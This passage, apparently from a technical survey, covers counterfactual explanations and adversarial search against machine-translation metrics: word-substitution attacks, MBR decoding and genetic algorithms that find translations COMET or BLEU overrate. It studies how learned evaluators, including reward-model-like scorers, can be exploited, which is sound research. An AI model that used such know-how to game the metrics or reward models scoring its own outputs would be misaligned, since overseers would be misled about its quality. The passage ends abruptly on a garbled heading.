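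Diversity means offering several different counterfactuals, since the closest one may change something the person cannot, such as their age. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and keep the different solutions. When the output is a number, the set can also cover several targets, as in the trial of the inverse metric, which used six targets per metric.

### Why thresholds are fragile

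A simple definition of a counterfactual for a numeric output requires a minimum change, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≥ ε. Spooner and colleagues object that the result can depend heavily on ε, and that nobody can know the right ε beforehand. Suppose a translation scores 0.50, changing one word raises the score to 0.58, and the next improvement, to 0.61, takes nine changed words. Raising ε from 0.07 to 0.09 then changes the counterfactual from one with one changed word to one with nine. Scores of 0.61 and 0.99 also both meet the threshold, although only one of them is close to the change the researcher wanted.

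Spooner and colleagues replace the threshold with a potential, a smooth function ρ that assigns a value to every output. The search then maximises ρ(f(x′)). Their main family of potentials uses

$$\rho(y) = z^2 e^{-z^2}, \qquad z = \frac{y - f(x)}{w}$$

where w is the desired change in output. The value is 0 at the original output, rises to a peak of about 0.37 when the output has changed by exactly w, and falls towards 0 beyond that. One-sided versions count only increases or only decreases.

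In the example above, a potential with w = 0.09 favors the one-word edit, giving it 97% of the peak value and the nine-word edit 91%. A threshold of 0.09 would have rejected the one-word edit. If w rises to 0.10, the nine-word edit scores higher, with 98% to 92%. The best answer still changes abruptly because the potential depends only on the output, not on distance, although Spooner and colleagues say that potentials resolve the fragility of thresholds. Potentials do remove the all-or-nothing cut-off. Near misses keep most of their value, so a researcher can accept anything above, say, 90% of the peak and take the closest. Choosing the closest requires a separate measure of distance, which in Spooner and colleagues' method comes from limits that the user sets, such as a maximum number of changed variables, or from an optional penalty.

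### Choosing the next query

A potential defines what to look for, and Spooner and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to look for it with few queries. The method fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to all the inputs and outputs seen so far. For any untried input, this surrogate predicts an output together with a range of uncertainty. The next query is the input with the largest expected improvement,

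$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\ \rho(\hat f(x)) - \rho^*\}\right]$$

where f̂(x) is the surrogate's uncertain prediction and ρ* the highest potential found so far. An input can rank highly because the surrogate predicts an output near the target, or because its output is very uncertain and might turn out to be near the target. After each query, the method updates the surrogate and calculates the expected improvements again.

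The surrogate predicts the model's output f rather than the potential ρ(f). Spooner and colleagues explain why with a small example in which f(0) = 0, f(1) = 2, and the potential peaks at an output of 1. If f is continuous, it must equal 1 somewhere between the two inputs, so a surrogate for f can guide the search there. A surrogate for the potential is fitted only to the values 0 and 0.07, which give no sign of a peak of 0.37 between the two inputs. On a model with two input variables, the search with a surrogate for f found the region of good counterfactuals after seven or eight samples, while the search with a surrogate for the potential had made no meaningful progress after eight.

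Modelling f also lets searches for different targets share queries, because the stored outputs do not depend on the target. For example, a search for a 10% increase can use queries made for a 50% increase. The searches for the inverse metric did not share queries in this way.

The surrogate only chooses which inputs to query, and the real model computes the output of every counterfactual returned. Freiesleben (2020) warns in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that explanations built on a surrogate may be unfaithful to the real model, but that warning does not apply here.

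### Incomes and taxi rides

Spooner and colleagues tested the method on two tabular datasets. In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether a person had a high income. They took everyone under 30 with a predicted probability of at least 90% and searched for changes that would lower it to 50%. Their method reached the highest potential of the four they compared, after few queries. It changed weekly working hours by 4.2 on average, against 10.2 to 12.3 for the others. Random search did better than both Bayesian optimisation with a surrogate for the potential and L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based method. It is therefore a baseline worth including when testing a new search method on a metric.

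The counterfactuals from Spooner and colleagues' method were not especially close to the originals, even though they had good values of the potential. The method changed age by 16.8 years on average, which is a lot for people under 30. The averages for the other three methods ranged from 15.3 to 18.4 years.

The second model predicted the duration of New York taxi rides from features such as distance, time and number of passengers. The search started from a ride of 0.41 km by one person on a Monday at 10 a.m. and aimed to make the predicted duration 20% longer. When it could change only one feature, it added 2.16 km, which increased the prediction by 19.6%. When it could change four, it added 0.92 km and two passengers and changed the day and hour, which increased the prediction by 20.9%. Two quite different rides therefore had nearly the same predicted duration.

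For a 10% increase in predicted duration, the search returned a ride that was 0.31 km shorter, with nothing else changed. The prediction rose by 10.1%, so the model predicts a longer duration for a ride of about 100 metres than for one of 410 metres. Spooner and colleagues suggest that traffic, location or some other confounding factor could explain this. The model may also be unreliable for such short rides. In either case, the search found an input with the requested output. Only data on real rides of about 100 metres could show whether the prediction is wrong.

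When Spooner and colleagues asked for a 100% increase, the best result was 57.9%, even with no limit on how many features could change. They confirmed by brute force that some targets were unreachable within the permitted ranges. This check can distinguish a failed search from a target that no permitted input can reach. It was feasible because the search could alter only four features, each within a narrow range.

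### Proving that a counterfactual exists, and finding one

Spooner and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any input to a given model produces an output in a given target set is NP-complete, so such a check is unlikely to be fast in general. The problem is in NP because running the model once is enough to check a proposed input. It is as hard as any problem in NP because it includes satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A model can compute such a formula and output 1 for true, so an input with output 1 exists only if the formula can be true.

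Nobody knows a fast method for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For a metric, this means that a search can prove that a text with the target score exists by finding one, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none. The result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out a quick answer for a particular metric and a short list of permitted edits, where enumeration works.

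Spooner and colleagues also prove a result about finding a counterfactual by following gradients. The task is to find a point where a further gradient step on the potential would barely move the input. This task is complete for CLS, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. The point where the steps stop need not be a useful counterfactual, so the result does not establish how hard useful counterfactuals are to find. With the potential z²e^(−z²), for example, the slope is zero at the original output, so the original input already meets the condition. The task that matters is finding the input with the highest potential, which is at least as hard. The CLS result also requires a model with gradients and continuous inputs, so it does not carry over directly to sentences.

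Spooner and colleagues prove that their search approaches the highest possible potential as the number of queries grows without limit. This is an advantage over methods that can get stuck, but the theorem doesn't guarantee how good the answer will be after 200 queries. They tested the search only on tabular data, and a Gaussian process for sentences would first need a way to represent them as numbers.

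### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The search for the smallest change that alters a model's output is older than counterfactual explanations. DeepFool, a 2016 attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label. Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They said attacks differ in practice because they usually make tiny changes to many pixels, while an explanation should change a few variables, and because the altered images often lie slightly outside the range of real ones.

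Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the changed features mean something to the reader, as income does and the brightness of a single pixel does not. According to Freiesleben, they deny that either of the differences proposed by Wachter and colleagues is part of the definition, because a badly chosen distance still yields a possible explanation and attackers have fooled classifiers with real objects.

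Freiesleben accepts that the same optimisation produces counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but argues that the two concepts differ. He imagines a classifier that is always right. A search can still find the image closest to a handwritten 3 that the classifier labels as a 9. This image is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because the label is correct.

He defines a counterfactual as an input with a different output at the smallest possible distance from the original. He defines an adversarial example as an input within some chosen distance ε of the original whose output is both different and wrong. It needn't be the closest such input, and an attacker may prefer one further away because it is more likely to fool other models too.

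The same search yields sensible explanations for loans but wrong labels for images. Freiesleben attributes this to images of different classes lying far apart, and to the training images filling only a minute part of the space of possible images. An input that is very close to a photograph but that the model labels differently is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable there. Loan applications have few variables, and the relations between them are simpler. Text resembles images, since nearly all strings of words are unlike anything in a metric's training data.

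In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derive conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derive upper limits on the distance between the methods' solutions and check these limits on several real datasets. This supports Browne and Swift's claim about the mathematics but does not refute Freiesleben, because even when two methods return the same input, whether the model's output for it is wrong depends on the correct answer, which neither method uses.

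The same is true of a search for a target score. If a metric always agreed with human raters, every text the search returned would deserve its score. Real metrics sometimes disagree with raters, so the search returns candidates that someone has to judge before any counts as adversarial. Judging is harder with scores than with labels, because raters disagree and someone has to decide how large a difference counts as an error. "My cat dates back two generations" is an adversarial example for BLEURT only if raters would score it clearly lower than BLEURT does.

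Some metric failures fit neither definition. A metric fails if it gives a good translation and a bad one the same score, but both of Freiesleben's definitions require the output to change.

### Whether a distant text can explain a score

Leiter and colleagues describe their inverse metric as an unconstrained adversarial attack or, depending on the definition, a source of counterfactual examples. Freiesleben's definitions of both require the closest text, and an adversarial example must also receive a wrong score. The inverse metric meets neither definition because it doesn't look for the closest text or require an error. Freiesleben's looser category of contrastive explanation fits better. A contrastive explanation presents any input with a different output next to the original, in a form that people can understand. If the target equals the original score, this category doesn't apply either,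 and Leiter and colleagues suggest viewing the result as a prototypical example of the score.

They defend distant texts on the ground that an explanation doesn't have to be close to the original sentence. This has some merit, because minor variants of one sentence are a poor answer to someone who wants to know what kind of text scores 0.2 under BLEURT. Wachter and colleagues themselves think that a varied set of counterfactuals is often more helpful than the single closest one. Altmeyer and colleagues add that counterfactuals are faithful by construction, because the search uses the model itself and not an approximation of it. This holds at any distance from the original, since the metric did give the text that score, however strange the text may be.

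A distant text contains changes that had nothing to do with the score. Freiesleben gives the example of a loan model that ignores gender. Suppose the closest counterfactual changes only the applicant's income, and a slightly more distant one changes both income and gender. The model approves both, but the second wrongly suggests that gender mattered. A distant input shows that a set of changes was enough to alter the output, not that all of them were necessary. Freiesleben still allows that such inputs can be relevant, though weaker, explanations.

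A counterfactual further from the original is also more arbitrary, because there are more candidates at that distance. With seven tokens and ten possible replacements for each, there are 70 sentences with one change, 35,000 with three and 10 million with seven. A text with every token replaced may be one of thousands with the same score. Such a text is good evidence about the metric, especially if its score is absurd, but it barely explains why the original sentence got its score.

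Extra queries can recover part of the explanation. The sentence about generations differs from the original in four words, so 14 intermediate sentences contain some but not all of the changes. One of them is "My cat lives since two generations ." If it also scored about 0.115, the other two changes would be unnecessary, and the unnatural verb phrase "dates back" would not be the reason for the higher score.

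## Word-substitution attacks on translation metrics

In two studies of German–English translation, a program alters the words of a translation until a metric's score drops sharply. The drop reveals a weakness in the metric only if the altered translation deserved a higher score. Leiter and colleagues ran the earlier study, in the 2022 paper that also proposed the inverse metric, to see whether existing attacks could find a metric's weaknesses automatically. They concluded that the attacks were unsuitable, because their annotators judged about 91% of the altered translations to be worse than the originals.

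### Three classes of score

Most word-level attacks stop when a classifier's predicted label changes, so Leiter and colleagues first had to turn scores into labels. They scored German–English translations from WMT19 with each metric and split each metric's scores at quantiles into three classes of equal size. They kept the 440 translations that were in the top class for every metric and made the bottom class the target, because making a translation worse is easier than improving it.

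The attack's target is the range of scores in the bottom class. To measure whether an edit that falls short of this range has at least moved the score towards it, Leiter and colleagues gave every score a probability for each class, based on its distance from the middle of that class.

An edit succeeds only if it lowers the score from above the middle class to below it. If a metric's scores are normally distributed, that class is 0.86 standard deviations wide, so every successful edit lowers the score by more than that.

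### How the attacks choose words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which first ranks the words in a text by how much deleting each one changes the model's output. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it collects up to 50 replacements whose word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. The vectors come from a set designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. TextFooler discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that make the sentence too dissimilar from the original, as measured by a sentence encoder (a model that turns a sentence into a vector). If a remaining candidate reaches the target, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the most damaging one and moves to the next word.

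BERT-Attack ranks words similarly, but masks each one instead of deleting it. Its replacements are the words BERT rates most likely at each position, given the complete sentence (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020, *BERT-ATTACK*). The original word stays visible because BERT would otherwise find "dog" just as suitable as "cat" in "I like the cat". Even so, BERT doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, and Li and colleagues filter out antonyms only when the task is to classify sentiment.

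TextFooler-Adjusted uses TextFooler's search with stricter constraints. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28. One edit had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. With these constraints, the average rating rose to about 4, but the success rate against BERT classifiers fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset.

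### What happened to the 440 translations

BERT-Attack and TextFooler succeeded most often, and changed the fewest words, against metrics trained on human ratings, such as BLEURT. They succeeded less often against metrics that compare word vectors, such as BERTScore, and least often against metrics that count matching words or characters, such as BLEU. Leiter and colleagues found this ranking counterintuitive, because a simple synonym should be enough to lower a count of matching words. TextFooler-Adjusted rarely succeeded against any metric, and its highest success rate was 22%, against TransQuest, a trained reference-free metric.

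Three of the researchers then annotated 240 successful attacks. They marked each altered translation as preserving the adequacy of the original (how fully it conveys the intended meaning), as worse, or as much worse. On average, they judged that about 9% preserved adequacy. One harmless edit changed "a huge step" to "a massive step", while a harmful one changed "several hours a day" to "several calendar a dag". TextFooler-Adjusted produced the least damaging edits, although the sample contained few of them.

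Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the translations scored against a reference, it was between 0.30 and 0.37 on the three-point scale and rose to 0.64 when the two degrees of damage counted as one category. The annotators therefore disagreed mainly about how bad the damage was. All three annotated the same 40 translations, and each marked three as unharmed. With those totals, a kappa of 0.64 means that any two annotators agreed on whether a translation was damaged in 38 of the 40 cases. All three agreed on only one unharmed translation, so they agreed that 36 were damaged.

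Leiter and colleagues sorted the successful attacks by sentence similarity and number of new grammatical errors, then drew 115 from the best tenth and 125 from the worst tenth. Because this leaves out the middle 80%, the 9% is not an estimate for all successful attacks. It does put a rough upper limit on the share of harmless edits in the best tenth. Even if every harmless edit in the sample came from there, they would make up only about a fifth of those 115.

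### Why "Tom" can't replace "Bill"

Leiter and colleagues explain the failure with the sentences "Bill is rich" and "Tom is rich". Replacing the name doesn't affect the sentiment, so a sentiment classifier should give both sentences the same label. But if the source is about Bill, the second sentence is a mistranslation, and a translation metric should give it a lower score.

Jin and colleagues had noticed the same problem in judging whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but it no longer does if "kid" is replaced with "girl" in the first sentence. People's labels for TextFooler's altered texts matched the labels for the originals in 92% of cases for film review sentiment and 85% for the inference task.

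An attack on a classifier preserves meaning so that the correct label stays the same. Morris and colleagues point out that a substitution can preserve meaning and still change the correct label, as when "why" is changed to "wherefore" in a task that distinguishes Modern English from Early Modern English.

In an attack on a translation metric, a word substitution must leave the correct score unchanged. Leiter and colleagues equate this with preserving meaning, which is nearly right for good translations. However, a grammatical error lowers a translation's quality even if readers can still understand it. And if a translation already contains the wrong name, replacing it with a different wrong name changes the meaning but hardly affects the quality.

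This also casts doubt on success rates as a measure of robustness. If most edits damage the translation, attacks will often succeed against a metric whose score reflects the damage, while a metric whose score doesn't will look robust. The annotations partly support this. The altered translations were least adequate when the attacked metric was MoverScore, which compares word vectors, so Leiter and colleagues think that it responded appropriately. The edits that lowered BLEU were less harmful on average, yet success rates alone would have suggested that BLEU was among the most robust metrics.

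### Comparing the metric's drop with the raters'

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, start from the same difficulty. A sentence encoder that checks whether an edit preserves meaning does much the same job as the metric under attack. If the encoder rates two sentences as similar and the metric gives them very different scores, either could be wrong.

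They therefore dropped the check on meaning and measured the damage instead. With H for the average human rating, h for the original translation and h′ for the altered one, the quantity of interest is

$$[M(s,h) - M(s,h')] - [H(h) - H(h')]$$

A positive value means that the metric's score fell by more than the raters' scores did, which Huang and Baldwin call overpenalization. One of their edits changed "a large pot" to "a large casserole". COMET's score fell by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95, a difference of 1.49. The raters also judged the edited translation to be worse, so some drop in COMET's score was justified, but the drop was too large.

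The test used about 19,000 German–English translations from WMT 2012, 2017 and 2022. An edit qualified if it lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation and raised the translation's perplexity under the language model GPT-2 by no more than 10. Perplexity is higher for text to which a language model assigns lower probability. Four methods searched for such edits. CLARE replaces, inserts and merges words by filling in blanks with a language model. The Faster Alzantot Genetic Algorithm substitutes words with similar vectors, Input Reduction deletes words, and DeepWordBug alters characters. The table gives the percentage of translations for which each method found a qualifying edit, with the range over the three years.

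| Search method | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 98.6–99.4 | 98.7–99.9 | 20.3–20.8 |
| Faster Genetic | 70.8–76.0 | 75.1–80.4 | 11.7–12.3 |
| Input Reduction | 38.2–43.8 | 31.0–34.2 | 50.0–52.8 |
| DeepWordBug | 6.8–10.9 | 6.6–12.3 | 9.6–18.0 |

COMET looks much more robust than BLEURT in the first two rows and less robust in the third. These figures don't establish which metric is better, because they don't show which edits should have caused a large drop in score.

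Human ratings provide that information for a subset. Ten fluent English speakers rated how well the original and altered translations expressed the meaning of the reference. They saw each pair side by side with the changed words highlighted, which Huang and Baldwin expected to make them exaggerate the difference. This makes the test conservative, because larger drops in the human ratings make it harder to show that a metric overpenalizes the change. The raters also received repeated items and deliberately damaged ones as controls. About a third of the completed batches failed these checks and were left out. The remaining data covered 2,800 pairs of translations, each rated by at least three people.

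In 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and search method, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human ratings did. Correlation with human ratings also fell in most cases. On the 2022 translations altered by CLARE and the genetic algorithm, it fell by more than 0.2 for BLEURT and more than 0.4 for COMET. Huang and Baldwin suggest that these metrics, trained on data from earlier years, perform poorly when small changes are made to translations that are better than those in their training data.

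This design answers most of the earlier study's objection, though two problems remain. It doesn't assume that an edit is harmless, and it can show that a metric's score changed too much even when the edit did real damage.

One limitation of these results is that the search keeps edits that cause a large drop in the metric's score, without using human ratings. Suppose the correct drop for every edit is 0.8 standard deviations, and the metric's drop is 0.4 too large half the time and 0.4 too small the other half. The metric is right on average, but only the drops of 1.2 pass the threshold of one standard deviation, so every edit the search returns appears to be overpenalized by 0.4. The 25 significant results are therefore good evidence that searches can find overpenalized translations, but they don't show that these metrics overpenalize small edits in general. Having people rate a random sample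 of edits, whatever the metric's score, would test that.

The other problem is scale. Huang and Baldwin divide the metric's scores and the human ratings each by their own standard deviation, but one standard deviation of COMET may not represent the same change in quality as one standard deviation of human ratings. Raters' random errors increase the standard deviation of their ratings, which makes a real difference look smaller in these units and so exaggerates overpenalization. The fall in correlation doesn't depend on the units, though selection still affects it.

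### A test without raters

Huang and Baldwin's other test uses BERTScore to compare the altered translation with the original translation as well as with the reference, which is possible because BERTScore measures the similarity of any two sentences. They looked for edits that left the altered translation within 0.3 standard deviations of the maximum similarity to the original but lowered its similarity to the reference by more than 0.4. One such edit, adding "good" before "Latin American ingredients", lowered similarity to the original by 0.27 and similarity to the reference by 0.40.

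These cases were rare. CLARE, the most successful method, found them for 160 of about 4,000 translations. Huang and Baldwin tried a similar test on BLEURT with 1,000 translations and found none. BLEURT treats the hypothesis and reference differently, so they averaged its scores in both directions to measure similarity. Few edits satisfied the resulting constraint.

The test is attractive because it needs no human ratings. BERTScore, however, is built from cosine similarities between word vectors, which don't behave like true distances. With a true distance, an edit can't increase a translation's distance from the reference by more than the distance between the original and altered translations. Suppose the reference, the original translation and the altered translation are vectors at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°. The altered translation has a similarity of 0.87 to the original, only 0.13 below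 the maximum, but its similarity to the reference is 0.50, which is 0.37 lower than the original's. This mismatch would occur even if all three vectors represented their sentences perfectly. Self-inconsistency is therefore a reason to be careful about treating BERTScore differences as measures of how much an edit damaged a translation. It doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong, or whether raters would object to either.

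### Deciding the right answer first

An input that scores in the target range shows a fault in the metric only if we know what the score should have been. Human ratings can establish this after the search, but sometimes it can be determined beforehand.

*Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes an extreme attack on SOME, a metric for systems that correct grammar. SOME gives grammaticality a weight of 0.55, fluency 0.43 and preservation of meaning 0.02. The attack scores 1,157,370 sentences on grammaticality and fluency alone, then returns the best one as the correction of every input. This output is clearly wrong even without human ratings, because a single sentence can't be the right correction for every text.

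Nobody appears to have repeated the attacks of Leiter and colleagues or of Huang and Baldwin on metrics from 2025 and 2026. The nearest recent work uses planned edits instead of a search. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) compares translations with versions that differ in only one respect. Experts vetted the edits, leaving 1,031 that introduce an error and 334 that are acceptable variations, such as adding a name's Chinese characters in brackets.

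Quinjica and colleagues report that the metrics mostly tolerated the acceptable variations, but that none reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title, such as "king" for "duke". They standardized the changes in each metric's scores and took a negative average to mean that the metric didn't penalize the edit. But standardizing normally subtracts the mean, and if they did so here, a negative value shows only that the score dropped less than average for that metric. Comparing edits under the same metric avoids this problem. COMET's average was −0.50 for wrong titles and −0.49 for added Chinese characters, so it penalized the error no more than the harmless addition. MetricX-24 was the most sensitive metric overall and penalized wrong pronouns strongly, but wrong titles much less.

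A metric can also lower its score too little when a translation contains an error. This is the opposite of overpenalization, and a search for large drops in score can't find it. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct translations. For most error types, the reference-free version of MetricX-24 gave the correct translation a better score than the altered one in only about 70% of cases. Some of the remaining cases may involve harmless edits, since the researchers' spot checks found only that more than 70% of the edits in each category were as intended.

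Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested name changes directly, but put the wrong name in the reference and left the hypothesis unchanged. Across seven kinds of alteration, people preferred the clean reference to the altered one 99.8% of the time. When names were swapped, xCOMET-XXL, a large successor to COMET, still scored the hypothesis higher against the altered reference in 27% of cases, and MetricX-24-XXL did so in 23%. The result for another metric, chrF, suggests caution about these figures. chrF counts matching character sequences, so a wrong name in the reference should usually lower its score, but the score rose by an average of 43 points out of 100, which is hard to explain if only the names changed.

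The search objective can also include an estimate of the correct score. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use one strong language model to write candidate texts and another as a "gold evaluator", and search for texts on which the gold evaluator and the attacked metric strongly disagree. Changing "Bill" to "Tom" doesn't improve this objective if both scores fall by the same amount. But the gold evaluator is also a learned metric, so the search can exploit its mistakes as well as the attacked metric's. Because the search uses the gold evaluator's scores, the gold evaluator can't also serve as a held-out metric, and people still have to check a sample of the texts.

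## Genetic search for translations that a metric overrates

Swapping words in a good translation can show that a metric's score falls too far, but it can't find a bad translation that scores too high. That fault is more serious when developers use the metric to choose translations or to train a translation system. Finding such a translation requires searching for higher scores and then checking the resulting text. The simplest search selects the highest-scoring translation from those a system has already produced, while a genetic algorithm also creates new ones.

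### COMET's choice from a hundred samples

A translation system gives each possible next word a probability. Drawing words at random according to these probabilities produces a different translation each time. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the sampled translation with the highest average score when each sample in turn serves as the reference. The "risk" is the expected loss from choosing a translation without knowing the right one, and the samples stand in for the translations that might be right.

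Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used COMET for the scores. In their version the chosen translation is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in C} \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} M(x,h,h')$$

where C is a set of 100 samples, x is the source and M(x,h,h′) is COMET's score for h with h′ as the reference. This takes 10,000 scores per sentence, though COMET only has to turn each sample into a vector once. The search never edits a text, so every error in the chosen translation is one that the translation system made by itself.

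One German source sentence says that Green left a band in 1970, three years after it was founded. With chrF++, a metric that counts matching characters and words, the method chose a stiff translation with the right year. With COMET, it chose one with the wrong year: "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." In most cases where the chosen translation had a wrong number, the majority of the samples had the right one, so agreement among the samples should have favoured the right number.

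To see how common this was, Amrhein and Sennrich ran the method on about 2,000 sentences from WMT 2021, half translated from German to English and half from English to German. They compared the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source, and the names of people with those in the human reference. The table gives F1 scores, which are 100 when the two texts contain exactly the same numbers or names. The first row shows beam search, the usual way to produce a translation, which looks for the most probable one.

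| How the translation was chosen | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| Samples, chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| Samples, BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| Samples, COMET 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Samples, COMET 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

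The scores for names are rough. A second human translation reaches only 73.7 and 77.7, and the 2020 COMET model does as well as BLEU in German–English. The scores for numbers are more reliable, because Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatches by hand. With every metric, about 3% of all numbers were false alarms, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". Real errors made up 4.4% of the numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET model and 16.6% with the 2021 model. The 2021 model was trained on MQM ratings by professionals and the 2020 model on direct assessments, so training on professional ratings did not prevent these errors.

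In a test at WMT 2021, COMET usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. But two real translations differ in many ways at once, and a wrong number has little effect on the score by comparison. Amrhein and Sennrich measured this effect by making a single change to a human translation and recording the fall in the 2020 model's average score against the 100 samples. Replacing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.024 in English and 0.011 in German. Replacing one letter in a random noun lowered it by 0.270 and 0.180, although a wrong digit is far more likely to mislead readers than a typo. The absolute difference between the scores of two human translations of the same sentence averaged 0.111. A translation with the wrong year can therefore outscore a correct one if COMET scores its wording slightly higher.

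Randomly sampled translations make poor references, which might have made COMET less sensitive to errors. Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with two human references and made the changes to beam search output instead. Every type of change then lowered the score more than before, but changes to numbers still lowered it by only 0.068 on average, compared with 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns.

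Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to repair COMET. They took translations from its training data, altered a number or a name in each, and subtracted a fixed penalty from its rating. This added about 61,000 examples to the original 640,000. With the largest penalty, the F1 score for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 in German–English and from 89.1 to 90.2 in English–German, where it was still below the scores for both BLEU and chrF++. Replaced digits remained the error that COMET penalized least. They suspect that XLM-R, the pretrained language model inside COMET, represents different numbers by very similar vectors and that further training on ratings can't easily undo this.

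### Tokens as genes

A sample of a translation system's output can only contain errors that the system makes. In *Breeding Machine Translations*, Jon and Bojar (2023) also start from such output, but then change it with a genetic algorithm.

The algorithm stores each translation as a list of slots, with an empty slot after every token and more empty slots at the end so that all the lists have the same length. It inserts a word by filling an empty slot and deletes a word by emptying a full one. The translations can therefore change length, unlike the texts in the mask search for the inverse metric.

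The starting population contains 40 translations of one sentence, 20 from beam search and 20 sampled, each copied 50 times to make 2,000. Each generation then goes through four steps:

1. Score every text with the metric under study. This score is the text's fitness.
2. For each text, draw two others at random and make the best of the three a parent.
3. Pair up the parents. With probability 0.1, cut both at the same random slot and swap the ends.
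4. Replace each word with probability 1/l, where l is the number of slots. Insertions and deletions have a tenth of that probability per slot.

The search runs for 300 generations.

In the step 2 tournament, the best text in a population becomes a parent three times on average, a text in the middle 0.75 times and the worst text never. If nothing altered the texts, copies of the best starting translation would make up 99.8% of the population after five generations, so nearly all later progress depends on new material.

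Swapping the ends of two sentences ignores grammar, so it can produce ungrammatical text. To illustrate the slots, Jon and Bojar use one sentence that begins "Genetic algorithm can be used" and another that reads "Genetic algorithm creates new solutions." Cutting both after the third word and swapping the ends gives "Genetic algorithm can new solutions." Such a text is removed from the population only if the metric gives it a low score.

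Replacement words come from one of three sources. The narrowest is the set of tokens in the starting translations. A Czech–English dictionary can add translations of each source word in all their inflected forms. The widest source is a list of English words, and Jon and Bojar used it to look for faults because it lets the search reach the most varied texts. (Some later searches, aimed at reward models, leave the rewriting to a language model.)

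With 2,000 texts and 300 generations, one sentence takes at most 600,000 scorings. That is about thirty times the average for particle swarm optimisation, the method that needed the most scorings in Yoo and colleagues' comparison of attacks. The number of different texts is much lower. At most half the slots hold words, so mutation replaces at most half a word per text on average and leaves more than half of the texts unchanged. A program that stored earlier scores could skip the repeats.

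Jon and Bojar report that a search with their slowest fitness function, the sum of a reference-based and a reference-free COMET score, took five days for 150 sentences on one graphics card, or 48 minutes per sentence. Because of this running time, they tested only the first 150 sentences of a Czech–English test set and did not tune the settings.

### When the score rises and another metric's falls

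To decide whether a high-scoring text is a bad translation, Jon and Bojar used a held-out metric, UniTE, which took no part in the search. Let O be the metric that the search maximizes, H the held-out metric, h₀ the best starting translation and h* the text that the search returns. The result counts as adversarial if

$$O(h^*) > O(h_0) + m_O \quad\text{and}\quad H(h^*) < H(h_0) - m_H$$

Both margins were 0.001. When O required a reference, the search used the human reference. The last column of the table shows average UniTE scores for the best starting translations and for the output of searches that used the English word list.

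| Metric maximized | Sentences where its score rose | Sentences where UniTE also fell | Average UniTE score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-free COMET | 148 of 150 | 142 | 0.327, −0.326 |
| BLEU | 150 of 150 | 113 | 0.324, −0.249 |
| Reference-based COMET | 128 of 150 | 57 | 0.477, 0.474 |

Jon and Bojar conclude that reference-free COMET is much easier to exploit than the reference-based version, although the two agree about equally well with human ratings of ordinary translations. The averages support this conclusion, since UniTE's score fell sharply when the search maximized reference-free COMET but barely changed when it maximized the reference-based version.

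The count of 57 is weaker evidence than it looks because the margin is only 0.001. Almost any edit changes UniTE's score by more than that, and an edit that leaves the quality unchanged should lower the score about half the time. UniTE fell in 45% of the sentences where reference-based COMET rose, which is no more than expected by chance, and in 96% of those where reference-free COMET rose. A margin based on how much UniTE's score varies between equally good translations would separate real failures from noise.

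The search also did poorly at maximizing reference-based COMET. With the word list, it reached an average COMET score of 0.837. With words from the starting translations and the dictionary, the same algorithm reached 0.897, and the average UniTE score rose to 0.588. Better translations with higher COMET scores therefore existed, but either the search through the word list missed them or the list lacked the necessary words. COMET overrates the odd phrases that this search returned, but they are far from the texts that COMET scores highest.

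Reference-free COMET failed with either vocabulary. The average fitness was 0.555 with dictionary words and 0.551 with the word list, while UniTE's average fell to 0.032 and −0.326, respectively. Here a more sensible vocabulary made the output less bizarre but still not good, so the problem is the metric.

### A model killed by a molluscan stalkier

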